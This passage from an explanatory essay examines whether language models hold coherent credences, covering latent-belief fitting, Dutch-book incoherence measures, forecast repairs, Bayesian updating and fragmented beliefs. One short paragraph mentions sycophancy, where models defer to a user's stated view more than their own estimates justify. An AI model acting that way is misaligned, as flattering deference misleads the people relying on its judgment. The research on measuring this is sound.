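Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. One patient is a 70-year-old man who reports no high blood pressure or diabetes.

The second domain is Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles discuss who among them is a werewolf and vote to eliminate suspects. The model reads the transcript of a game that other language models played, but only the parts that one innocent player could observe. It judges whether a particular other player is a werewolf.

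In the third domain, the model reads the materials of a social-science experiment and forecasts which of two groups gave the higher average answer. In one experiment, people read about either rising share prices or the best mobile phone networks and then said whether blue-collar workers had become better off.

The model answered 16 questions about each case, reasoning in writing before each answer. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for a decision between two options. One of these left the stakes to the model, for example by simply asking whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 formed four matched sets of three, each built around a number *r*. When *r* is 4, the three questions about a kidney patient are:

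- whether to accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise
- whether to screen the patient, if missing the disease costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy person
- whether to screen the patient, if the rule is to screen when the probability of disease is at least 20%

Suppose the model's credence in the disease is *p*. The bet has an expected value of 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 0.2. In the second question, the expected loss is 4*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it, so screening is better when *p* is above 0.2. A model with a credence of 0.3 should therefore say yes to all three questions, and one with a credence of 0.1 should say no to all three. In general, the threshold is 1 ÷ (*r* + 1). The other sets used 2, 9 and 19 for *r*, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

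### From the hidden number to the answers

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z*. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is:

logit(chance of "yes") = α + β × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Each question has its own α and β, which a program fits to the model's answers. β is always positive, and a larger β means a sharper switch from "no" to "yes" as *z* rises. The threshold is the *z* at which the two answers are equally likely, and its logit is −α ÷ β. If the threshold is 0.2, the chance of "yes" is:

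| *z* | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.995 |

For the stated probability, they use a beta distribution, which describes quantities that vary between 0 and 1:

stated probability ~ Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ)

The average of this distribution is *z*, and φ measures how precisely the model reports it. If *z* is 0.3, the standard deviation of the stated probabilities is 0.1 when φ is 20 and 0.05 when φ is 83. A formula similar to the one for decisions covers the two questions with five options.

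Without restrictions like these, one number could encode any behaviour. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible patterns, so a four-digit decimal could label every pattern and reproduce all the decisions without resembling a belief. Smolin and Wilder prevent this by requiring the chance of "yes" to rise with *z*, and *z* to account for everything the answers to a case have in common. These requirements closely resemble the two conditions that Yamin and colleagues tested. Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number and replacing the formula for decisions with a more flexible curve, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

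Suppose, for example, that *z* can only be 0.1 or 0.3, that both are equally common, and that β is 3 for every question. We ask whether to screen a patient at a threshold of 20%, and the model answers yes. In the table, this answer has a probability of 0.83 if *z* is 0.3 and 0.08 if *z* is 0.1, so the probability that *z* is 0.3 rises from 0.5 to 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.08), or about 0.91. We can now predict the model's answer at a threshold of 10%. The probability of a yes is 0.98 if *z* is 0.3 and 0.5 if *z* is 0.1. Our prediction is therefore 0.94, compared with 0.74 before the first answer.

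### How well one number predicts the rest

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the formulas on some of the cases and made predictions about others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the 13 decisions and used it to predict the three answers.

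One measure of success was the concordance index. It takes pairs of cases to which the model gave different answers and measures how often the predictions put them in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions removed 60% to 90% of the squared error that comes from always predicting the model's average answer. Less capable models scored much lower. These scores measure consistency, not accuracy, so a model that was consistently wrong about who the werewolf was could still score well.

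Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting answers to a kind of question left out of the fitting. They used the same α and β for all 12 matched decisions, and replaced logit(*z*) with the difference between logit(*z*) and the logit of the threshold implied by the prompt. They could then fit the formula to a model's decisions about thresholds and error costs and predict its bets, or fit the formula to two domains and predict decisions in the third.

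For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate when both the domain and the type of question were new, and removed roughly 60% to 80% of the squared error. For weaker models, they became much less accurate. The success with capable models is better evidence of a credence than success on familiar questions, because a program could predict the answers to familiar questions by learning a separate habit for each.

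An observer may not need all 16 answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other available answers together. Smolin and Wilder measured predictive power as the concordance index minus 0.5. For example, if the index is 0.90 for the full set of answers and 0.87 for the stated probability, the share is 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or about 93%. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute.

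This fits the suggestion that noise explains some of the failures in the medical study by Yamin and colleagues. When Smolin and Wilder used the inferred *z* in place of a single stated number, the decisions of highly capable models contained little information about the truth beyond *z*. But they inferred *z* from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, which would lead them to understate any further information in that decision.

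Models seem to be less reliable when they report the reasons for their choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) asked models to choose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. A formula fitted to earlier choices predicted about 80% of new ones, but the formula's most influential attribute matched the one the model named only 61% of the time. Some mismatches are probably harmless, since two attributes can have almost equal influence.

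### Thresholds that depend on the wording

A model's answers can be predictable even if it doesn't follow the instructions exactly. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the fitted thresholds with the ones in the prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones for all three types of question. The thresholds for Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further away and differed between questions that should have been equivalent. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher *z* than the one at which they acted on the same stakes described differently.

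Inaccurate stated probabilities can't explain this difference. The scale of *z* comes from the stated probability, so if a model always stated half its credence, its thresholds would look too low for bets, error costs and stated thresholds alike.

Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make a higher threshold for bets rational. If a model counts each lost point double, then when *r* is 4 it accepts the bet only if 4*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), so its threshold rises from 0.2 to 1/3. Aversion to unknown odds could also raise the threshold. Tak and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-4B, when it reasoned in writing, showed little aversion to losses but strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. The kidney bet has unknown odds, and the model can avoid them by declining. It can't avoid them in the question about error costs, because either decision could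 be a mistake. A model might also be reluctant to recommend a bet on whether someone is ill.

Offering a bet might instead change the credence itself, as Ramsey feared. Suppose it halves the odds that the model gives to the disease. A model that would otherwise have a credence of 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2, now has odds of 1 to 4, or a credence of 0.2. It is then indifferent to the bet when *r* is 4, just like the model that counts losses double. The two models would also make the same choices for every other value of *r*, so the fitted formula can't distinguish a changed credence from a changed attitude to losses.

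We can get more evidence by asking for a probability and a decision in the same answer. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The stated probabilities also differed by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for sampling noise, from those the models gave before they saw any payoffs.

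The researchers then trained the models on examples in which the decision followed from the model's own original probability, which reduced both problems. In new subject areas, the models still applied the decision rule about as well, but their probabilities moved more. When the payoffs took an unfamiliar form, the models made more mistakes in applying the rule, though their probabilities stayed stable. This suggests that forming a stable credence and acting on it are partly separate skills in these models.

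Larger models from earlier generations were also sensitive to wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models including GPT-4o chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the prompt described the outcomes as losses rather than gains.

At least one strong model still shows this sensitivity. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain number of tokens. They varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options and the phrasing. The indifference point moved by less than 0.2 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but by up to about 1.5 tokens for Claude Opus 5, which was also more risk-averse. Smolin and Wilder tested no Claude models, so the thresholds they found for GPT-5.6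 Terra may not be typical of all strong models. Risk aversion alone wouldn't count against a stable credence, because an observer can learn that a model needs better odds before it bets, but a threshold that moves with the phrasing is harder to allow for.

### Whether the hidden number is a belief

Interpretationists such as Goldstein and Lederman attribute a belief to a system when doing so predicts its actions well enough. On this view, the results for the most capable models support attributing beliefs to them, at least in these three domains. The view has no specific threshold for predictive accuracy, so the weaker models are harder to classify.

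Smolin and Wilder think that even the weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities. Suppose a model says an event is 60% likely but refuses a bet that gains 2 points if it happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any credence above 1/3, so the two answers seem to conflict. But if the model reliably accepts such bets only when it states a probability above 70%, one hidden number can still predict both answers. Zynda's suggestion that only the order of credences is real may suit such a model better than it suits people, because the model's answers put the cases in a fairly consistent order even though it doesn't use the numbers consistently.

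Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. If a hospital calculator worked out a patient's risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, then answered the same 16 questions, one number would predict its answers almost perfectly. But few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill.

An interpretationist could reply, as Dennett does about thermometers, that we can explain the calculator better by its formula than by beliefs, but nobody has a comparably simple formula for a language model that can also judge Werewolf players and forecast experiments. *AI Wellbeing* describes another option, supplemented interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it only if certain background conditions also hold. Someone who accepts this view can exclude the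 calculator, but has to say which condition it fails and whether language models meet it.

The condition might concern what happens inside the model. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards to models' activations. In large models, the activations tracked truth well, and altering them reliably changed behaviour, but they were only moderately coherent. A sceptic who requires a coherent internal representation could still have doubts about models whose answers fit a single number. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires any particular internal state, but they think researchers can use behavioural tests to learn what to look for inside a model.

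Their own evidence is limited to single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns. It also reveals little about the models' utilities, because the prompt supplied the payoffs or the threshold in 12 of the 13 decisions. In the remaining decision, if a model with no instructions about costs started to recommend screening at a *z* of 0.1, we could infer that it weights a missed case of kidney disease nine times as heavily as an unnecessary screening. But if the model's thresholds depend on the wording, a slightly different question might give a different ratio.

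## Betting against incoherent forecasts, and finding the nearest coherent ones

Smolin and Wilder looked for a single number that could explain a model's many answers about the same event. If a model has credences, its answers about different events should also be consistent. We can check this without knowing the model's utilities or waiting to see what happens, because we only compare its answers with each other.

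Suppose an agent will take either side of a bet on any event, at a price equal to the probability it states. A Dutch book is a set of such bets on which the agent loses money whatever happens. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities an agent states for a finite list of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use the theorem to measure how incoherent a model is. They asked models how a stock's price would change the next day, compared with its usual daily variation. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a modest fall (up to one standard deviation), 0.3833 to a modest rise, and 0.8167 to a modest change in either direction. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833.

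An opponent can exploit this by betting on a modest fall, betting on a modest rise, and betting against a modest change. Each bet has a stake of 1, meaning that the losing side pays 1 if the event happens:

| What happens | Bet on a modest fall | Bet on a modest rise | Bet against a modest change | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest fall | 0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | 0.0334 |
| Modest rise | −0.4000 | 0.6167 | −0.1833 | 0.0334 |
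| Anything else | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | 0.8167 | 0.0334 |

The stakes add up to 3, so the sure profit is about 0.011 per unit staked. The measure has to limit the stakes somehow, because an opponent who could bet without limit could make an arbitrarily large profit from even the smallest inconsistency.

### Why the profit equals a correction

With more events, an opponent has many combinations of bets to choose from. A linear program finds the best one. This is a standard kind of calculation that maximizes a quantity subject to limits, where everything depends on the unknowns only through sums and fixed multiples. Here the unknowns are the stakes, one for each event, with a negative stake for a bet against the event. For each possible outcome, the opponent's profit is the sum over all the events of

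stake × (1 if the event happens, otherwise 0, minus the stated probability)

The program looks for the stakes that maximize the smallest of these profits, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1.

The opponent's sure profit also equals the size of the smallest correction that would make the forecast coherent, if we measure a correction by the largest change it makes to any single number.

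To see why, suppose some coherent forecast differs from the model's by at most 0.02 on every event. If the coherent probabilities were right, a bet at the model's prices would have an expected profit of at most 0.02 per unit staked. An opponent's guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so it is also at most 0.02. In the stock example, moving each of the three numbers by 0.0111 closes the gap of 0.0334, so no bets on these events can guarantee more than 0.0111, which is the amount the bets in the table guarantee.

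The two quantities also match in every other case. Andrews and Sarkar prove this with the minimax theorem from game theory, which implies that some set of bets always reaches the limit. De Finetti's theorem follows, because a forecast is coherent exactly when it needs no correction, and it needs no correction exactly when no opponent can be sure of a profit.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

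Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date between August and December 2025. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form: each range, each pair and each set of three. They asked each question in a fresh context. In total, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including answers to the variations described below.

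The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, with an average sure profit of 0.0021. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with 0.199, roughly a hundred times as much. Making one of Mistral's forecasts coherent would require changing at least one of its numbers by 20 percentage points on average. Rounding doesn't explain even the smaller profit. The models gave four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

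The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, or average squared penalties, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, perhaps because daily returns are so hard to predict. A forecaster can be perfectly coherent without knowing anything about the stock. For example, one who always gave each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25 would be coherent and would have a Brier score of 0.214 whatever happened, which is within the range of the 15 models.

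The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of them had training data from after the dates in question, which could have improved their accuracy.

Incoherence increased when the questions had more logical connections. Adding events can never lower measured incoherence, since it gives an opponent more bets to choose from, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared two kinds of sets of equal size. In the first kind only, the answers about combined events had to add up to an answer about a single event, such as one stock's return falling in a given range. GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent on the first kind, both for two stocks on one day and for one stock on two days.

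### Remarks about coffee and phone batteries

Andrews and Sarkar then added short remarks from the person requesting the forecast. One was "I had coffee this morning, by the way." In others, the person said they felt scared or optimistic, had savings in the company, had a phone battery at 70%, or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. At least six of the seven remarks made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. The remarks about the gut feeling and optimism raised incoherence the most, by about tenfold.

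A gut feeling could do this because the same remark accompanied every question, including questions about opposite events. Suppose a model would have given an event 0.3 and its opposite 0.7 without the remark, but the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The answers are then 0.34 and 0.70, which add up to 1.04, and an opponent who bets against both makes a sure profit of 0.02 per unit staked. Someone's optimism might be evidence about a stock, but a model that treated it as evidence should have lowered its probability of a fall as it raised its probability of a rise.

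Adding relevant information didn't always help. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the model more coherent, but telling it to do the counting itself made it much less coherent. Including a news headline about the company also made it less coherent.

Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence. When the experimenters asked each question five times, 95% of the answers were the same every time, so averaging them made only a modest difference.

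However, asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced incoherence almost to the level of rounding error. The model may only have been making the numbers add up, so this isn't strong evidence that one set of credences lies behind its separate answers. Andrews recommends testing coherence within a single role, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. The coffee drinker's questions meet that condition, since the model was a forecaster throughout. A defender of single credences would therefore have to say that even a trivial remark can make the model use a different set of credences.

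### A repair that scores better whatever happens

To repair the stock forecast, we raise the probabilities of a modest fall and a modest rise by 0.0111 each and lower the probability of a modest change by the same amount. The new numbers are 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, which add up correctly before rounding. The table compares the total squared errors of the two forecasts:

| What happens | Stated forecast | Repaired forecast |
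|---|---|---|
| Modest fall | 0.54052 | 0.54015 |
| Modest rise | 0.57392 | 0.57355 |
| Anything else | 0.97392 | 0.97355 |

The repaired forecast is better by 0.00037 in every row. We can treat the three probabilities as the coordinates of a point in space. All the coherent forecasts lie on the plane where the first two coordinates add up to the third, and so do the three possible outcomes, (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The repaired forecast is the point on the plane closest to the stated one, so the line between them meets the plane at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the stated forecast to any outcome is the squared distance from the repaired forecast to that outcome plus the squared distance between the two forecasts, which is 3 × 0.0111², or 0.00037.

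Joyce's argument for coherence relies on the fact that we can improve any incoherent forecast in this way. De Finetti proved this for squared error, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended it to every continuous proper scoring rule. No forecast can beat a coherent one in every possible outcome. So de Finetti had two criteria for coherence, one based on bets and the other on penalties, and *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) confirms that the same forecasts satisfy both.

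Moving each number only half as far also helps. It halves the sure profit and reduces the squared error by three quarters as much as the full repair does. Konek writes in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* that the philosopher Julia Staffel uses a general result of this kind to explain why being less incoherent is better even for someone who will never be fully coherent. Konek accepts the strategy but thinks it needs a small adjustment.

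The guarantee covers only the total score, so an individual forecast can get worse. If the stock moves by more than one standard deviation, for example, 0.411 is a worse forecast of a modest fall than 0.400 was. This may help explain a disappointing result in Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues' *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They built a program that took a question, generated logically related questions, asked GPT-4o-mini about all of them, and made the answers coherent. It then kept only the corrected answer to the original question. The program became more consistent on the kind of check used for the correction, but it didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

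The corrected answers weren't even guaranteed to pass the check used to correct them. Suppose a model answers a question with 0.5, a rewording of it with 0.6, and a rewording of the rewording with 0.7. The program corrects the first answer to about 0.55 by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 0.65 by comparing it with the third, so the two corrected answers still disagree.

Paleka and colleagues did find that some inconsistencies were a good sign of inaccuracy. One of their ten checks was whether the probability of "P and Q" equals the probability of P times the probability of Q given P. On questions from forecasting websites, failures of this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. Other checks, such as one on "or" questions, were poor guides to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models from 2024, and better models tend to be both more consistent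 and more accurate for other reasons.

### Other distances and other repairs

The stock example is unusually simple because the smallest possible largest change and the smallest total squared change lead to the same repair. They often don't. Suppose a model answers three wordings of one question with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. A coherent forecast gives all three the same probability, but which probability is nearest depends on how we measure distance:

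| What we minimize | Repaired probability |
|---|---|
| The largest change | 0.35 |
| The total squared change | 0.30 |
| The total squared change, with the third answer counting three times as much | 0.38 |
| The total change | 0.20 |
| The total logarithmic distance | 0.28 |

The logarithmic distance is the extra penalty we would expect from the stated number under a logarithmic scoring rule if the repaired number were right. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, show that for a repeated question, minimizing this distance gives the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1/4, 1/4 and 1, so the repaired odds are about 0.40, or a probability of 0.28.

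Each proper scoring rule has its own distance, and the guarantee of a better score holds only if we use the distance that matches the rule we score with. If the event in the example doesn't happen, the three stated answers have a total squared error of 0.33. The repair to 0.30 lowers that error to 0.27, but the repair to 0.35 raises it to 0.37.

With some distances, several coherent forecasts can tie for nearest. In the stock example, moving one number by 0.0334 gives the same total change as moving all three by 0.0111 each. Hess and Levine prove that the nearest coherent forecast is unique for a large class of distances, including the squared and logarithmic ones. These distances add up a penalty for each event, and each penalty grows faster as the change gets larger.

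The choice of weights depends on where the numbers came from. Suppose the first two answers were frequencies in 10 independent observations each, and the third was a frequency in 30. The event then happened 2 + 2 + 15 = 19 times in 50 observations, so the best estimate is 0.38, as in the third row of the table. We could choose weights this way for experts with known records, but it's much harder to say how much evidence a language model's answer to each wording of a question is based on.

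In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compares several ways of measuring how incoherent an agent is overall. Some are based on the loss from a Dutch book, others on the distance to the nearest coherent credences, and another on finding parts of the agent's credences that are coherent. Staffel favours one Dutch book measure and a distance measure that corresponds to it.

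The two kinds correspond because the limit on the stakes determines the distance. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake, so their measure gives the largest change. If we limited each bet to a stake of 1 instead, the sure profit would equal the smallest total change, which is 0.0334 in the stock example. With a limit on the total stake, the sure profit depends only on the worst inconsistency, while with a limit on each bet it also depends on how many there are. Suppose a model gives the same three incoherent answers about a second, unrelated stock. With a limit on the total stake, the sure profit is still 0.0111, because an opponent gains nothing by spreading the bets. With a limit on each bet, it doubles to 0.0668.

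### Answers that depend on a hidden cause

Current models pass many simple coherence checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of each possible cause of an event separately, and the typical total was within 0.02 of 1. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) found that the probabilities GPT-4o, an older model, gave for a claim and its negation added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 in 59% of cases. The tasks were different, so the two results don't directly measure progress.

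Potash's main test was harder and concerned the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each possible cause, weighted by how likely each cause is. One prompt describes reports from several newspapers about whether a textile plant will close. Some newspapers are careful and others careless, and the model has to judge which kind each one is from its past record. The correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if that newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it isn't, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

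Potash asked for each of these numbers in a fresh context and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The gaps are in log-odds, where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The last column covers only gaps above 0.5, and shows how often the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one:

| Model | Average gap | Gaps above 0.5, out of 130 | Implied answer closer |
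|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 2 | too few cases |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 4 | too few cases |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16 | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 20 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 25 | 64% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 26 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 32 | 28% |

For the top two models, the average gap was less than 2 percentage points. Longer reasoning didn't seem to narrow the gap. These two models wrote the least before answering, and when a rewording led a model to reason longer about the same question, its gap was no smaller.

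Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to see whether the gaps were stable. Gemini and GLM had gaps of the same average size, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over wordings would remove much of its inconsistency. Gemini's gaps tended to stay on the same side of zero for a given question, so collecting more answers would measure its inconsistency more precisely but not remove it.

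A large gap was a useful warning of error. Within every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a gap below 0.1. But the last column shows that we can't tell from the gap alone which answer to correct. A good repair would give more weight to the implied answer for Gemini and to the direct answer for Haiku. We learn this by comparing the answers with the truth, a step that a coherence test was supposed to make unnecessary.

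### The model's credences, or advice to it

A user who only wants good forecasts can adopt the repaired numbers whether or not the model believes them. Someone trying to read the model's credences can't assume that it does, because any set of probabilities can be repaired. If a program picked 14 probabilities at random, they would still have a nearest coherent forecast, but nobody would say that the program had those credences. The size of the correction is better evidence of belief. Hess and Levine suggest that if several estimates from a model's internal activations are nearly coherent, we might say that the model "has beliefs" about the events. If they are far from coherent, the model may have no beliefs about the events, or we may have looked in the wrong place.

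We could instead take the incoherent numbers as the model's real credences. De Bona and Staffel (2021) take this view of agents in general in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, which is about how someone with incoherent credences should respond to new evidence. On this view, the repaired forecast is advice to the model, which gave a modest fall a credence of 0.400 and would do better with 0.411.

A third possibility is that the model has coherent credences but distorts them when it reports them. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) proposed this kind of explanation for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models. They asked the models for probabilities involving pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. For example, the probability of A plus the probability of B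 without A, minus the probability of "A or B", should be zero.

The errors followed the same pattern as people's errors. Sums with as many added terms as subtracted ones came out close to zero, sums with one extra added term came out too high, and sums with two extra came out about twice as high. We would expect this if each report is a compromise between the underlying credence and 0.5. Each report would then contain the same small constant, and the constants would cancel only in sums with as many added terms as subtracted ones. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern, but these models' answers varied with the question.

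If this explanation is right, the nearest coherent forecast can lead us away from the model's credences. Suppose a model has credences of 0.1 in A, 0.2 in B without A, and 0.3 in "A or B". It reports 0.8 times each credence plus 0.1, which gives 0.18, 0.26 and 0.34. The first two reports add up to 0.44, so the smallest squared correction lowers each of them by 0.033 and raises the third by the same amount:

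| | A | B without A | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Report | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Repaired report | 0.147 | 0.227 | 0.373 |

The repaired report is closer to the credences for the first two events but further from the credence for "A or B". To recover the credences, we would have to subtract 0.1 from each report and divide by 0.8, which requires knowing how the model distorts its credences.

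Bets could help us choose between these explanations. As in the points version of Ramsey's method, we could look for the sure payment that the model finds as good as a bet that pays 100 points if "A or B" is true. A payment near 30 would support the hidden credence, one near 34 the report, and one near 37 the repaired report. None of the models in these studies placed a bet, so we don't know whether they would accept the bets in a Dutch book against them. A model that reasons in writing might notice that three such bets together would lose it money, and refuse the last one.

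## Credences that change with the prompt

A model needs to have several bets in the same context to detect that together they would lose it money. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of logically related future events, both in separate chats and in a single chat. In separate chats, the answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability law. In a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

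Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the laws of probability but have no lasting representation, shared across chats, to apply them to. That may be right, but random variation could also produce many Dutch books, because an opponent can profit from any difference between two answers to the same question. We therefore need to know why a model's answers differ to find out what it believes.

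### Four explanations for one conflict

Suppose a town's river floods only after heavy rain. We give a model the weather data and ask how likely a flood is this week. When the prompt tells it to answer as a weather forecaster, it says 0.3. When the prompt tells it to answer as an insurer, it says 0.1. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something we can observe:

| Explanation | What we should observe |
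|---|---|
| Noise around one credence | Over many repetitions, the two prompts have the same average answer |
| A reasonable response to information in the prompt | The change matches what the model's own estimates imply about that information |
| A fault of elicitation | The stated numbers differ, but the model makes the same choices under both prompts |
| Several bodies of belief | Choices and answers about related events change too, as a different credence would predict |

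Noise is the easiest to check for, because we only have to repeat the questions. To check for a fault in the elicitation, we can offer the model sandbags. Suppose they cost 2 and prevent a flood from doing damage worth 10. The expected damage is 3 at a credence of 0.3 and 1 at a credence of 0.1, so the model should buy them only at the higher credence. If it buys them under both prompts, 0.1 is probably not the insurer's real credence.

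We can also compare stated probabilities with a model's activations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) did this in games where players have to infer hidden information. In early rounds, the beliefs decoded from activations changed much more rationally than the stated ones, so some of the error came from how the models reported their beliefs. But the models' updating got worse as the games went on, and better reporting wouldn't fix that.

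### When the prompt contains evidence

A remark about coffee or a phone battery shouldn't change a forecast, but other remarks should. Suppose we add to the forecaster's prompt that the river warden expects a flood. In separate chats, we ask how likely the warden would be to expect one if a flood was coming, and if it wasn't. The model answers 0.7 and 0.3. Bayes' rule combines these estimates with the original credence of 0.3:

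new credence = (0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5

If the model now outputs 0.8, it has deferred to the warden more than its own estimates justify. *BASIL* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to study sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models depart from Bayes' rule when they take in evidence in different ways. Filbry and colleagues explain that the benchmark was calculated from the model's own probabilities for four fixed hypotheses and for the evidence under each one. Some ways of taking in evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities don't describe the world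 accurately.

Suppose the correct figures for the warden are 0.6 and 0.4, not 0.7 and 0.3. The right credence is then 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39. A model that moves to 0.4 violates Bayes' rule by its own estimates, but its credence is closer to the right one than that of a model that calculates 0.5. So a change that fails the test may still be a reasonable response to the prompt, because the error may be in the model's stated estimates about wardens.

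More capable models seem to follow Bayes' rule more closely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models updated more consistently. Filbry and colleagues had models try to identify an animal in a version of Twenty Questions, and compared each model's updates with those Bayes' rule gives for the model's own estimates. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it reasoned in writing, but without written reasoning every model strayed from the rule after only a few.

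### Beliefs in fragments

The forecaster and the insurer had the same weather data. If their answers still differ after many repetitions, and their choices differ too, the model may have more than one set of beliefs.

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that a person's beliefs can be split into fragments that guide them in different situations. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that these beliefs belonged to separate fragments, which never guided him all at once. When he put them together, he changed his mind about the directions.

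Robert Stalnaker developed the idea in 1984. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) explains that Stalnaker thought each of a person's actions can follow from a coherent view of the world even if the actions don't all follow from the same view.

Elga and Rayo describe what an agent believes relative to the task the agent needs the information for. In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), they describe Jack, who can't say who lives in apartment 23-H when asked. But if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. If we say that Jack believes Ogden lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore use an "access table", which lists the information available to Jack for each kind of question.

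When beliefs come in degrees, each row of the table pairs a type of situation with a coherent set of credences. In that situation, the agent should maximize expected utility according to the credences in that row. For our model, the situations are types of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Heavy rain | Flood, given heavy rain | Flood | Buys sandbags for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
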